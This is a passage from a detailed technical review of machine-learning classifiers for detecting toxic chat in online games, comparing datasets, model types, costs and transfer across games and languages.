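Before fine-tuning, the researchers continued RoBERTa's original training on unlabelled game chat, a method called domain-adaptive pretraining. The network predicts hidden words, such as "gud" in "git gud noob", and so learns how players use them without labelled examples. The researchers also added special tokens to mark who sent each message. RoBERTa processes these tokens like words, whereas ToxBuster adds its speaker data to the numbers that represent every token.

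Their best Dota 2 classifier flagged 71% of toxic messages and passed 83% of acceptable ones, for a balanced accuracy (the mean of the two rates) of 77%. Unlike an average weighted by class size, this measure is not inflated by the large number of acceptable messages, but it does not show how many flags are wrong. Toxic messages were so rare that only 17% of this classifier's flags were correct. If a third of the messages had been toxic, about as in the Siege dataset, roughly two thirds of the flags would have been correct at the same two rates.

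Although many messages depended on context, the classifiers did better with only the sender's own messages than when the input also included other players' messages. In the ToxBuster experiment, however, including other players' messages improved the results. Several differences between the studies could explain this discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is the amount of labelled data. Yang and colleagues trained on 60% of the data from 1,392 Siege matches, equivalent to about 835 matches. A longer input contains more useful information but also more irrelevant words, and a network needs many examples to learn which words to ignore. A network trained on about 100 matches may learn accidental patterns from the other players' lines that do not hold in new matches.

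The labelling rules also made the sender's other messages unusually important. Taunting counted as toxic only if it was constant, so a classifier had to know what else the sender had typed, but it may not have needed other players' messages. Ubisoft's annotators, by contrast, could label a single taunt as an insult.

In Modern Warfare III, a typed message may also answer something said aloud, so the other players' typed lines can leave out part of the conversation. The sampling rules increased the advantage of using the sender's own messages, because every player in the chosen matches had sent at least three. Ubisoft deliberately chose a sample with a lot of chat, which probably gave ToxBuster more interaction between players to learn from.

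ToxBuster gained only half a point from history and speaker data on CONDA's 1,921 Dota 2 matches, so the amount of data cannot be the whole explanation. Yang and colleagues suspect that the lack of team-only chat and the merging of messages limited the gain. Their relabelling probably limited it too, because most of the lines they labelled toxic contain a listed word and can be recognised without history.

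Some of the differences within the study by Schurger-Foy and colleagues may also be due to chance. They reported each result at the best learning rate (how strongly each example changes the network) and the best length of training. Picking the best of several attempts tends to inflate scores, and with so few matches it could also change the ranking of classifiers with similar scores. Training the same classifier on 100, 300 and 800 matches, with and without the other players' lines, would be a more convincing test of whether those lines begin to help as the data grow.

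### Newer models

In July 2026, Schurger-Foy, Kocielnik and colleagues published *Context-Aware Toxicity Detection in Game Chat*, a journal version of their study. Their method, contextual domain-adaptive pretraining, inserts the player and team markers during continued pretraining as well as fine-tuning, so the network can learn how senders and teams relate to the chat before it trains on any labels. They report that this consistently outperformed strong alternatives in both games with only about 100 labelled matches.

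Ubisoft gained much less from continued pretraining. Yang, Tullo and Rabbany trained a multilingual relative of RoBERTa on 74 passes through a week of chat from two games. The average macro F1 rose from 40.7 to 41.0 and the average weighted F1 from 84.06 to 84.13. These gains are too small to distinguish from random variation between runs. Ubisoft had far more labelled chat, so its classifier could learn much of the slang during fine-tuning. Continued pretraining is probably most useful to a studio with plenty of old chat and little money for annotators. Ubisoft's experiment did not isolate the effect of player and team markers during pretraining, which may explain some of the other researchers' gain.

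Other game-chat models from 2026 provide less evidence about the value of reading the conversation. *In-game Toxic Detection* (Jia, 2026) presents a network that assigns a category to each word in Dota 2 chat. The network outperformed existing models on CONDA, and Jia says it captures the global context. But CONDA's word labels come from lists, so high scores on them are no evidence that the network uses context well.

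For the GameTox competition, Guragain and colleagues combined two transformers, DeBERTa and a multilingual version of RoBERTa. When the two models give different labels, a set of rules selects one, partly based on whom the message is aimed at. This could help distinguish "I'm an idiot" from "you're an idiot" without any earlier messages. It would not help with "nice one", because those two words don't show whether the sender is sincere.

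*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* (2026) describes a competing system whose developers added comments from outside games to DeBERTa's training data, though they acknowledge that social media and game chat differ sharply in style. The extra comments may provide more examples of rare categories, but they cannot teach a network how players in a match respond to one another.

### Judging a message by its sender's record

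A player's earlier behaviour is also context. The weekly averages that Schurger-Foy and colleagues calculated predicted toxicity with a balanced accuracy of up to 74%. This may partly explain why the sender's own messages worked so well as input, since they show what kind of player wrote the current line as well as clarifying its meaning.

Such a record can help when the text is ambiguous. Suppose "nice one" is twice as common among toxic messages as among acceptable ones. If 2% of a player's messages are toxic, the odds that a "nice one" from that player is toxic rise from 2:98 to 4:98, a probability of about 4%. If 40% of another player's messages are toxic, the odds rise from 40:60 to 80:60, or about 57%. A system that blocks messages with a probability above 50% would block only the second player's message. If the records are accurate and similar players behave similarly, this causes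 fewer errors overall than treating both messages alike.

But it also means the two players face different rules. The player with the bad record may have meant the compliment, and could not avoid the block by choosing inoffensive words. The record may also be wrong, because it consists of the classifier's own earlier classifications. If the classifier misclassifies an abbreviation that a player uses often, each mistake raises the player's average and makes the next mistake more likely. A player who has improved would also remain more likely to be blocked until the old messages no longer counted.

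The 74% may not hold for ordinary players either, because everyone in the sample had typed at least 50 messages that week. A weekly average based on five messages would be much less reliable. New accounts have no record, so a banned player could escape a bad record by opening a new account. Keeping a record across matches also requires the publisher to store and link more personal data than a classifier that discards its data after each match.

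Some companies already use this information. GGWP, which sells moderation software to game studios, lists five things that its system considers: the message, the conversation, the game context, the sender's reputation and the relationships between players. Relationships are easier to justify as evidence than reputation, because friends often insult each other in fun, and a friendship can change what a message means. A bad reputation makes an insult more likely but does not change what the player typed, so it is a better reason to prioritize an ambiguous message for human review than to block it automatically.

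## Large language models as labellers and as live classifiers

A large language model can classify chat from written instructions, called a prompt, without training on labelled lines. A studio could give it the game's rules and the message "git gud noob" and ask for a category. The studio can then use the answers as training labels for a small classifier such as ToxBuster, or act on them directly while people play. A model that produces training labels processes each line once and can run slowly, but a live classifier has to process every line that players type, ideally before anyone reads it.

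### Transferring labels between datasets

Ubisoft wanted ToxBuster to work in more languages but had few labels outside English. Other researchers had published labelled comments in many languages, but with definitions of toxicity that did not match Ubisoft's. Ubisoft's own categories also change. The company has since split threats into life-threatening and other threats, and made sexual content a separate category. Yang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to convert existing labels to Ubisoft's categories:

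1. Take a dataset that people have labelled for some form of abuse.
2. Reduce their labels to "toxic" or "acceptable".
3. Have GPT-4o-mini label every line afresh, as toxic or acceptable and by category.
4. Keep only the lines on which the people and the model agree about toxicity.

These invented lines show the result:

| Line | People | GPT-4o-mini | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| gg wp | acceptable | acceptable | kept as acceptable |
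| uninstall, idiot | toxic | toxic, insult | kept as an insult |
| nice one | toxic | acceptable | discarded |
| kill him | acceptable | toxic, threat | discarded |

The researchers tested the method on English game chat that three annotators had labelled unanimously. GPT-4o-mini's weighted F1 score for the category was 38% on the lines it labelled toxic, and 79% on those that the annotators had also labelled toxic.

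Much of that improvement is automatic, because the filter removes the lines that people consider acceptable, and any toxic category would be wrong for those lines. The two scores imply that the annotators had labelled only about half to two thirds of the model's "toxic" lines as toxic. The 79% measures only how well the model chooses a category once people have confirmed that a line is toxic. With Ubisoft's newer categories, this score was only about two thirds. Unanimously labelled lines are also the easiest to classify, so the test shows how the method performs under favourable conditions.

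Yang and colleagues then converted 15 public datasets in Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. They named the result MLSNT, for Multi-Lingual Social Network Toxicity. They discarded from 10% of the lines in a Japanese dataset to 69% in a German one, and kept about 154,000 of roughly 240,000 lines overall.

The discarded lines include the disputed cases that are most important for training a classifier, such as sarcasm and coded insults. The remaining lines are mostly clear examples. On real chat, the MLSNT-trained model's macro F1 ranged from 19% to 59%, depending on the language and game.

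But many of the discarded lines were probably not borderline. The published percentages imply that in HASOC, the German dataset that lost 69% of its lines, GPT-4o-mini labelled 85% of the toxic posts as toxic, but also 77% of the acceptable ones. The corresponding figures for TOCAB, a dataset in Traditional Chinese, are 39% and 33%, which is little better than guessing. These results suggest that the model and the original annotators were applying different definitions of toxicity, although the method assumes that their definitions roughly match.

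When the model's labels agree so little with the annotators', the filter mostly discards usable human labels. It removed 61% of TOCAB's toxic posts, yet TOCAB still supplies 42% of the lines in MLSNT. The filter also keeps any mistake that the annotators and the model both make.

Yang and colleagues had planned to have moderators review the discarded lines but were unable to. Reading all of the roughly 85,000 lines once, at five seconds each, would take about 120 hours, much less than the 800 hours estimated for Ubisoft's original labels. The moderators would spend that time on lines where human judgement adds the most, but they would need to know all the languages.

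### Correcting a model's suggestions

For GameTox, Naseem and colleagues had annotators correct ChatGPT's labels. This saves time because confirming a label is quicker than choosing one, but it also makes annotators more likely to defer to ChatGPT, especially when a message is ambiguous and they have thousands more to check. If, for example, ChatGPT mislabelled 10% of the messages and the annotators missed half of these mistakes, about 2,100 messages would have wrong labels, more than the "other offensive" category contains.

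Naseem and colleagues do not report how often the annotators changed a label, so readers cannot tell how much they deferred to ChatGPT. This omission is more serious because the published prompt lists the five toxic categories and tells ChatGPT to return only a category, with no option for non-toxic messages. Yet 81% of the final labels are non-toxic. Either the published prompt is incomplete, ChatGPT returned labels outside the list, or the annotators corrected about four in five suggestions.

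Deference to a model's suggestions could also inflate agreement between annotators. Two people who accept the same suggestion agree without having judged the message independently. Researchers could check for this by having annotators label a few hundred messages without suggestions and comparing the results. The comparison would also show whether language models have an unfair advantage when tested on labels that another language model suggested.

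### Generating examples of rare abuse

Some developers also have language models write training examples, because real threats and extremist messages are rare. Guragain and colleagues added 631 messages written by Claude Opus 4.6 to the GameTox competition's training data, mostly examples of threats, extremism and hate. This raised their DeBERTa classifier's macro F1 on the test data from 0.52 to 0.57.

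Pulipaka used a model to paraphrase real messages and concluded that the best share of generated text was 5% of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. Macro F1 was 0.62 with 5% generated text, 0.46 with 7% and 0.59 with 10%. There is no obvious reason why 7% should be so much worse than both 5% and 10%, so random variation in the rare categories probably explains much of the pattern.

A large model can also explain the labels. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* used Qwen2.5, a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that a network learns), to write explanations for 5,000 training messages. One explanation identifies a Polish swear word and describes "uninstall" as an attempt to demean a teammate. The small classifier received these explanations during training but only the messages when classifying new chat, so the large model added no computation at that stage. Together with two other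 changes to the training, the explanations raised macro F1 by 3.7 points, but the paper did not measure how much of the gain came from the explanations alone.

### Prompted models against trained classifiers

Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats*, compared several kinds of classifier on Dota 2 messages labelled toxic or clean. The simplest turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and applied a basic classifier trained on Wikipedia comments. Another was DistilBERT, fine-tuned on Dota 2 chat. They also prompted GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and one version of the prompt included the five labelled messages most similar to the one being classified.

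| Method | Messages tested | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Time per message | Cost per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 654 | 81% | 94% | 61% | 0.035 s | $0.50 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | 654 | 94% | 95% | 92% | 0.1 s | $5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 100 | 79% | 63% | 84% | 0.7 s | $1,400 |
| GPT-4 | 100 | 91% | 83% | 91% | 1.1 s | about $1,400 |
| GPT-4 with similar examples | 100 | 88% | 75% | 94% | 1.3 s | about $1,650 |

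Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen conclude that prompted models cost about 2,600 times as much as embeddings and that DistilBERT offers the best overall balance. The second conclusion is plausible, but their test does not show that DistilBERT is more accurate than GPT-4. GPT-4 was tested on only 100 messages, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 84% to 95%. Toxic messages made up 32% of those 100 but, judging by the other classifiers' scores, about 45% of the 654 used to test them. High precision is easier to achieve when more of the messages are toxic.

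DistilBERT also had the advantage of being trained on 2,613 of the Dota 2 messages, although the paper says the Dota 2 data was used only for testing. It could therefore learn the game's slang and the annotators' habits, whereas GPT-4, with the basic prompt, had to decide whether a message was "toxic or clean" without a definition of either word. None of the classifiers received earlier chat, so the test does not show whether a large model is better at following a conversation.

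The listed costs are also doubtful. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have almost the same listed cost, although OpenAI charged far more for GPT-4. Prompts with five fixed examples are listed as slightly cheaper than prompts with none, even though they are longer and OpenAI charges by the amount of text.

Those fixed examples lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 79% to 67% and GPT-4's from 91% to 83%. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) reports that with newer models, too, labelled examples brought little or no improvement over the best written instructions.

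In tests on GameTox, large models did worse than a much smaller one, but their results suggest that they had little or no training on the task. Naseem and colleagues report macro F1 scores of 0.65 to 0.74 for three models with about 7 billion parameters, and 0.89 for a BERT model that learned message and word labels together. They do not say whether they trained the larger models on GameTox or only prompted them. The larger models' accuracy was 68% to 74%, below the 81% that a program would get by labelling every message non-toxic. When Pulipaka fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a newer model of similar size, it reached 88%.

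The 0.89 is probably not a macro F1 score either. Guragain and colleagues trained a BERT model with the same accuracy, 89%, but its macro F1 was only 0.54. The 2026 competition allows a better comparison because everyone used the same test messages. *syuhhh@EEUCA 2026* (Shi, Wang and Zhao, 2026) describes the winning system, which was trained first on unlabelled game chat, then on toxic text in several languages, and finally on GameTox.

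| System | Parameters | Preparation | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-large (Shi and colleagues) | 0.56 billion | trained | 0.70 |
| DeBERTa and XLM-RoBERTa (Guragain and colleagues) | 0.46 billion together | trained, plus rules | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 (Pulipaka) | 8 billion | trained | 0.62 |
| DeBERTa (*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026*) | 0.18 billion | trained | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o-mini (Pulipaka) | undisclosed | prompted only | 0.41 |

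Training mattered more than model size here. Pulipaka also tried XLM-RoBERTa-large, the model behind the winning system, but it scored only 0.30 on the validation data. The prompted model, GPT-4o-mini, scored far below every trained system in the table, mainly because it assigned the rare categories too often. It was a small model from 2024, so its score is a poor guide to what the best 2026 models could do.

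Prompted models do better when they only have to separate toxic messages from acceptable ones. *Toxicity in Twitch Chats* tested Phi-4, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter model, by prompting it to classify livestream chat. Its agreement with three human judges averaged a kappa of 0.53, close to the 0.55 between the judges themselves. On a separate collection of general online text, its F1 score was 94.5%, compared with 92.3% for a fine-tuned relative of RoBERTa. So a prompted model can match a trained one on a broad distinction, but a trained classifier is better at reproducing a particular publisher's categories.

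### Speed and cost in 2026

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and smaller models can do similar work faster. *BELLS-O* (2026) tested how well models detect harmful text entering and leaving chatbots. Qwen3Guard, an 8-billion-parameter language model trained specifically to recognise harmful content, caught 95% of harmful inputs and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless ones. It took under 0.25 seconds. A much larger general model, gpt-oss-120b, caught 93.5% and took about 0.7 seconds.

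*CoPE* (2025) presents a model with 9 billion parameters that applies whatever written policy a publisher supplies, so the publisher can change the rules by editing the policy instead of collecting new labels. The model takes less than 0.2 seconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor.

Neither test used game chat, so the accuracy figures may not carry over to two-word messages full of slang. The speeds are more likely to carry over, since shorter messages take less time to process. These models exceed the 0.1-second limit that Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen suggest for live chat, but few players would probably notice a 0.25-second delay, since typing even a short message takes longer than that.

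Other designs are still too slow. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* tested models that also read images. Gemma 4 took 0.95 seconds with written instructions alone and 14.7 seconds with examples chosen separately for each item. A fixed set of examples requires less computation because the computer can reuse its stored work on the unchanging part of the prompt. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports that making a model write out its reasoning also adds delay.

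In the Twitch study, researchers set aside common harmless messages such as "gg" and ran Phi-4 on about 17.3 million others. This took 306 hours on four A6000 graphics processors, or about 16 messages per second. At that speed, ten million lines would take 177 hours on four processors, or 708 processor-hours. To keep up with ten million lines a day, a publisher would need about 30 processors running constantly, and more at busy times.

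If renting one processor costs $1 an hour, the daily bill is about $710. The alternative is to send the lines to a company that charges by the token. If each line takes 300 tokens for the rules, some earlier chat and the message, ten million lines take three billion tokens. The rental and token prices below are assumed round numbers, and the other rows use the 2025 estimates.

| Method | Per million lines | Ten million lines a day |
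|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | $0.50 | $5 |
| Fine-tuned DistilBERT | $5 | $50 |
| Small model at $0.10 per million tokens | $30 | $300 |
| Phi-4 on rented processors | $71 | $710 |
| Large model at $2 per million tokens | $600 | $6,000 |
| GPT-4 in 2025 | $1,400 | $14,000 |

The old cost argument therefore holds only in part. On these assumptions, a small language model costs roughly six to fourteen times as much as DistilBERT, and a large publisher could afford either. Running a large model on every line is still expensive. *GMP* (2026) similarly concludes that, for moderation in general, mid-sized models can handle most routine content, while the strongest may be too slow and expensive for live use.

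The running cost also excludes the cost of labelling data to train a classifier. If a studio paid annotators $20 an hour for the 800 hours of labelling that Ubisoft's dataset required, the labels would cost $16,000. At ten million lines a day, using DistilBERT instead of Phi-4 would save that much in less than a month. At 100,000 lines a day, it would save less than $7 a day and take more than six years to recover the money. Prompting can therefore be cheaper for a small game, if it is accurate enough.

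There is still a strong case for using a trained classifier in a large game. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) found that fine-tuned models such as BERT matched or beat prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets, at much lower cost and with less delay. Those datasets contain film reviews, news and encyclopedia entries, so the result supports the competition's findings but adds no evidence about chat.

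### Passing uncertain lines to a larger model

A publisher can run a small classifier on every line and, as Roblox does, send only the uncertain ones to a larger model. In Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen's proposed design, word rules first remove obvious abuse. An embedding classifier then estimates the probability that each remaining message is toxic. Messages below 5% appear in the chat, and the system removes or flags those above 95%. The rest go to a larger model, and the hardest cases go on to a human moderator.

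If the cheap classifier is DistilBERT and it passes 6% of ten million daily lines to Phi-4, DistilBERT costs $50 a day and Phi-4 costs about $43 to check the 600,000 lines it receives. The total of $93 is about an eighth of what Phi-4 would cost alone. Only the uncertain lines have to wait for Phi-4. The publisher can hold them back until they have been checked, or show them at once and remove the toxic ones afterwards.

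The main weakness is that the larger model never receives the lines that the first classifier confidently mislabels. Suppose 500,000 of the ten million lines are toxic and the first classifier gives 100,000 of them a score below 5%. Those lines appear in the chat however good the larger model is, so recall cannot exceed 80%. Lines such as "go back to the kitchen" could easily be among them.

Guragain and colleagues' competition system shows how common confident mistakes can be. Its two small classifiers agreed on about 94% of the test messages, and a set of rules decided the other 6%, about 320 messages. This raised macro F1 from 0.60 to 0.64. The complete system still made about 500 mistakes, so at least 180 of them must have been on messages where both classifiers agreed.

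Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen overlook this when they estimate the benefit for moderators. They reason that a first stage with 81% accuracy would classify about 80,000 of 100,000 daily messages and leave 20,000 borderline ones for people. But 81% accuracy means that about 19,000 of the 100,000 classifications would be wrong, not that the classifier would have low confidence in those messages. It may assign high confidence to many of its errors and low confidence to many correct classifications. Their design also sends uncertain lines to GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 before DistilBERT, which was cheaper and more accurate in their test. Reversing that order would probably improve the design, which they did not test as a whole.

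*GLiNER Guard* (2026) better supports dividing the work between small and large models. Its small classifiers were competitive on the main moderation tests and cheap enough to run on everything, but larger models did better on ambiguous cases and in other languages. A publisher could also estimate how much abuse the small classifier misses by sending the larger model a random 1% of the lines that the small classifier lets through. This would cost about $7 a day at the price assumed for Phi-4.

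The two kinds of model can also work together on every message. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) describes a system for livestream chat in which a language model turns each message into an embedding and a light classifier classifies it. Including information about emotes, the small pictures that Twitch users type, reduced false positives. Because the language model has to process every message, this design saves less computation than one that uses the language model only for uncertain messages.

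### Refusals and model updates

Developers train many language models to avoid producing abusive text, and this can interfere with classifying it. The Twitch researchers chose Phi-4 partly because it refuses or filters abusive content less than models such as Llama 3. Even so, about 0.06% of its outputs (more than 10,000 messages) were not the required "yes" or "no". The researchers do not report how many of these were refusals.

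The researchers left those messages out of their analysis, but a live system has to decide whether to show or block each one. If a model refuses mainly when a message is especially vile, showing every unanswered message would let through some of the worst abuse. Holding these messages for another classifier is safer and, at 0.06%, would affect few players.

Refusals also limit the training examples that a model can write. *ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* avoided refusals by having Qwen2.5 write sentences with placeholders, which a program later replaced with real extremist terms. Guragain and colleagues suspect that Claude Opus's safety training made the abuse it generated less realistic. A classifier trained on such examples may recognise politely worded threats more readily than the misspelled ones that players type.

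Replacing the model can change which messages are flagged, even if the publisher keeps the same prompt. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same instructions and 100 messages. GPT-3.5 wrongly flagged 16 of the 68 acceptable messages, and GPT-4 wrongly flagged six. This was an improvement, but a player whose usual joke suddenly passed or failed could not tell why. Another update could make the classifier stricter, or make it better overall but worse for one category.

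Rewording the prompt can have a similar effect. Yang and colleagues tried two prompts with GPT-4o-mini on the unanimously labelled chat, keeping the settings and the policy the same. The model's labels matched the annotators' on 133,951 lines with one prompt and 127,392 with the other.

Using a company's online service adds the risk that the company will update or withdraw the model on its own schedule. A publisher that runs its own classifier can keep a fixed version, so it can reproduce an old decision when a player appeals. This is easiest with a small trained model, but it also works with a larger one that the publisher can download. Before switching versions, the publisher can run both on the same recent chat and have moderators read the lines on which they disagree. The total number of flags could stay the same even if many decisions change. If both versions flag 5% of ten million lines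 a day but share only half of those flags, the new version would flag 250,000 lines a day that the old one allowed, and allow 250,000 that the old one flagged.

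## Moving a classifier to another game, language or year

A classifier learns from chat in particular games and months, but the publisher then runs it on chat that keeps changing. It can lose accuracy because players start using new words or taking offence at different things, or because the publisher redefines its categories.

New vocabulary can cause errors. In World of Tanks, "Kill that Tiger" is an order to shoot at a tank, but a classifier trained without tank names may label it a threat. Norms can also differ when the words are the same, so "git gud noob" may pass as banter in a fighting game but not in a farming game. Definitions of toxicity can change too. For Ubisoft's newer categories, Yang and colleagues instructed GPT-4o-mini to put any mention of alcohol under "Controversial / Potentially Toxic Topic". "Gg, off for a beer" would therefore count as toxic, even though neither the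 players nor their language had changed.

Justen, Müller and Niemann (2022), in *No Time Like the Present*, describe such changes with probabilities:

P(text, label) = P(text) × P(label | text)

New vocabulary changes how often each message occurs, P(text). New norms and definitions change how likely a given message is to count as toxic, P(label | text). A publisher can detect new vocabulary by counting words in unlabelled chat, but detecting new norms or definitions requires people to label new lines, because the chat may look the same as before.

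### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Yang and colleagues trained a separate version of ToxBuster on each of four datasets and tested every version on all four. Each version only had to classify lines as toxic or not. The scores appear to be weighted F1. The last row shows the score a program would get if it never flagged anything, calculated from the share of toxic lines.

| Trained on | Siege (2021) | For Honor (2022) | Dota 2 (2017) | News comments (2018) |
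|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siege | 85 | 89 | 78 | 60 |
| For Honor | 82 | 90 | 82 | 42 |
| Dota 2 | 73 | 86 | 85 | 90 |
| News comments | 67 | 76 | 82 | 95 |
| Nothing (never flags) | 55 | 69 | 66 | 88 |

The classifiers transferred well between the two Ubisoft games. The Siege model scored 89 on For Honor, one point below the model trained on For Honor.

On news comments, the Siege model scored 60 and the For Honor model 42, far below the 88 that a model would get by flagging nothing. Only 8% of the comments are toxic, so scores this low mean the Siege model must have wrongly flagged about half of the acceptable comments, and the For Honor model about 70%. The length of the comments may partly explain this, because ToxBuster classifies each word. If one flagged word is enough for a text to count as toxic, a model that wrongly flags 1% of harmless words would flag 3% of harmless three-word Siege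 lines but 42% of harmless 55-word comments.

Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern in the table to both subject and date. They argue that game chat resembles other game chat, and that the Dota 2 model did well on news comments because both datasets are older than Ubisoft's. But the model's score of 90 on those comments is only two points above the score for flagging nothing, so it may have flagged very few of them. The table also cannot separate the effect of subject from that of date, because the two recent datasets are also the two from Ubisoft games, labelled under the same guidelines. Testing the effect of date would require chat from one game in different years.

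The evidence about subject matter is slightly stronger. The model trained on Dota 2 chat beat the one trained on news comments by 5 points on Siege and 10 on For Honor, even though the two training sets are only a year apart. But the sets also differ in message length and in what their annotators counted as toxic.

The Dota 2 model fell 13 points short of the Siege model on Siege, but only 4 points short of the For Honor model on For Honor. Different definitions of toxicity probably explain this too. The Dota 2 labels have no category for spam, so more Dota 2 chat would not have taught the model Ubisoft's rule about it, and spam is far more common in Siege than in For Honor.

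### Starting from a neighbouring game

A studio with a new game has to decide how much of its chat to label. Yang and colleagues took the Siege model, trained it further on growing amounts of For Honor chat, and compared it with models that had learned only from For Honor. These are weighted averages over all nine categories:

| For Honor lines used | For Honor only: precision | For Honor only: recall | Siege first: precision | Siege first: recall |
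|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 84.1 | 85.8 |
| 691 | 76.5 | 81.4 | 84.0 | 85.2 |
| 25,448 | 84.2 | 85.2 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| 62,528 | 84.9 | 85.6 | 85.2 | 85.9 |

Without any training on For Honor chat, the Siege model nearly matched the model trained on 62,528 For Honor lines. With three annotators per line and five seconds per judgement, labelling those lines takes about 260 hours. Also training the Siege model on them raised its precision by one point and its recall by 0.1 points.

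These results are weak evidence that a studio needs no labels of its own. The weighted averages mostly reflect acceptable lines, so the new labels could have helped a lot with threats without changing the averages much. The move was also easy because both datasets were in English, were only a year apart and used identical definitions.

Results conflict on how well classifiers trained on online comments work on World of Tanks chat. Guragain and colleagues tested toxic-bert, a Detoxify model trained on comments, and got a macro F1 of 0.32, against 0.54 for ordinary BERT. They conclude that training on comments hurts performance on game chat. But they froze toxic-bert's network and trained only a small classifier on top of it, while they appear to have fine-tuned all of BERT. That difference could explain much of the gap.

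*ShriNep@EEUCA 2026* reports the opposite effect. Its developers converted the labels of 16,225 toxic Wikipedia comments to the GameTox categories and added them to the training data, which raised DeBERTa's macro F1 from 0.525 to 0.551 and its accuracy from 81% to 89%. Guragain and colleagues reached 89% with DeBERTa without the Wikipedia comments, so the extra data may mostly have made up for a weak baseline. It did increase the number of threats in the training data from 60 to 538, but the Wikipedia threats are worded differently from those in the game. The developers contrast "I know where you live and I will make you pay" with the game's "hope ur family die in fire".

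Pulipaka first trained a classifier on chat from another game, Dota 2. It scored 0.68 on the validation data and about 0.55 on the test data. Pulipaka attributes the drop to this earlier training, but the score of a system trained without any Dota 2 chat dropped further, so the cause is probably something else.

Guragain and colleagues say their system can move to another game if developers replace one word list, which covers more than 400 tanks, map locations, roles and game mechanics. The list lets the system distinguish "kill that Tiger" from "kill yourself". They did not test this on a second game, and the claim seems optimistic because other rules look up whole messages and single words in the labelled World of Tanks data. A new game would therefore need new labels as well as a new word list.

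### One model for several games

A publisher that trains a separate classifier for each of its games has to update, test and run all of them. In their later work, Yang and colleagues compared four approaches on two unnamed Ubisoft games. The first trained a separate model for each game, and the second trained a single model on chat from both. The third took that mixed model and trained it further on one game. The fourth also trained on mixed chat, but added a token at the start of each input to identify the game. The table gives macro F1, averaged over five runs.

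| Approach | Game 1 | Game 2 | Both games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 42.8 | 38.8 | 40.8 ± 0.9 |
| Mixed | 45.1 | 39.9 | 42.5 ± 0.7 |
| Sequential, ending with game 1 | 46.3 | 40.4 | 43.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sequential, ending with game 2 | 44.2 | 40.2 | 42.2 ± 1.5 |
| Game token | 45.4 | 40.9 | 43.2 ± 1.1 |
| Game token, game not given | 45.2 | 40.8 | 43.0 ± 1.2 |

The game token works like an extra word. The network learns numbers for it during training and can use them when it represents the rest of the input. If one game has a map with a kitchen, the network could learn that "go to the kitchen" is less likely to be toxic after that game's token. The researchers also included a token for an unknown game, but never trained that token. A publisher can use it for lines whose game is unknown.

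If the ± figures are standard deviations, each five-run average is uncertain by roughly half a point. Pooling the data therefore probably helped, since the token model beat the separate models by 2.3 points. It also scored 0.7 points above plain mixing and 0.2 below the best sequential model, but both differences could easily be chance. When the researchers moved the token from before the chat history to just before the current line, the score fell to 41.8, slightly below plain mixing, but that drop could easily be chance too.

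The model's score also fell by only 0.1 points without the token identifying the game. Either the model could identify the game from the chat, or the distinction between these two games hardly mattered. Either way, most of the improvement over separate models came from the additional data rather than the token.

The stronger reason to use the token is that it makes the classifier easier to maintain. To add a game, developers add one token and retrain once, whereas sequential training requires them to train on all the games together, then on individual games, and then compare the resulting models. Plain mixing is even simpler, but the token takes almost no extra work and might help more when the games differ more. The researchers tested the unknown-game token only on the two games in the training data, so it is unclear how well it would work on a new game.

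### Other languages

About 80% of one week's chat in these games was in English, followed by French, German, Japanese, Portuguese and Russian. Yang and colleagues trained a multilingual ToxBuster on their English game chat and on MLSNT, the public datasets they had relabelled with GPT-4o-mini's help. They then sampled 450 lines of real chat per game and language, and one annotator who knew the language and the games checked each set.

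| Language | Game 1: macro F1 | Game 1: weighted F1 | Game 2: macro F1 | Game 2: weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 59 | 61 | 57 | 76 |
| Portuguese | 48 | 69 | 33 | 67 |
| Russian | 39 | 57 | 45 | 62 |
| French | 36 | 66 | 45 | 83 |
| Japanese | 19 | 72 | – | – |

The Japanese result is almost useless as a measure of how well the classifier handles Japanese. Yang and colleagues found that most of the Japanese lines were translated from another language or written to evade the filter, and contained no normal, comprehensible Japanese.

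The researchers also point out that German scored higher than English, which scored 45, but the two tests used different kinds of sample. For the other languages, the researchers aimed for 50 lines from each category that the model had predicted, which can raise scores considerably. Suppose 10,000 lines contain 50 threats, and the model labels 50 lines as threats, of which 25 are correct. Precision and recall are both 50%, so F1 is 0.50. If a sample contains all 50 predicted threats and 400 of the other 9,950 lines, it will include only about one of the 25 missed threats, assuming they are spread evenly. Recall then appears to be 96% and F1 rises to 0.66, although the classifier is the same.

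Relying on one annotator adds uncertainty, because nobody can check how often a second German speaker would have agreed. The paper also does not state whether annotators saw the model's predictions, which could have swayed them.

Adding languages also lowered the English score. The original BERT version averaged a macro F1 of 43.2 on the two games, and the multilingual version averaged 41.0. Yang and colleagues write that the extension does not hurt English performance, but that is true only in comparison with an English RoBERTa model that scored 40.7.

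The training data are a likely reason for the uneven results. The listed sources include Twitter, Weibo, news sites and video comments, but no game chat. Players give orders and mock each other's skill in two or three words, whereas people on social media argue about politics and social groups in whole sentences. French Twitter data could teach a classifier many insults but contain no examples of the French word for "uninstall" used as an insult.

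Some of the datasets are also unbalanced. The only French one has 3,203 lines after relabelling, and 94% of them are toxic. With only about 200 acceptable lines to learn from, the network could learn to treat French itself as a sign of toxicity. Of the Russian lines, 92% are subtitles from the cartoon *South Park*. Chinese has more training data than any other language in MLSNT, but the researchers report no test on Chinese game chat.

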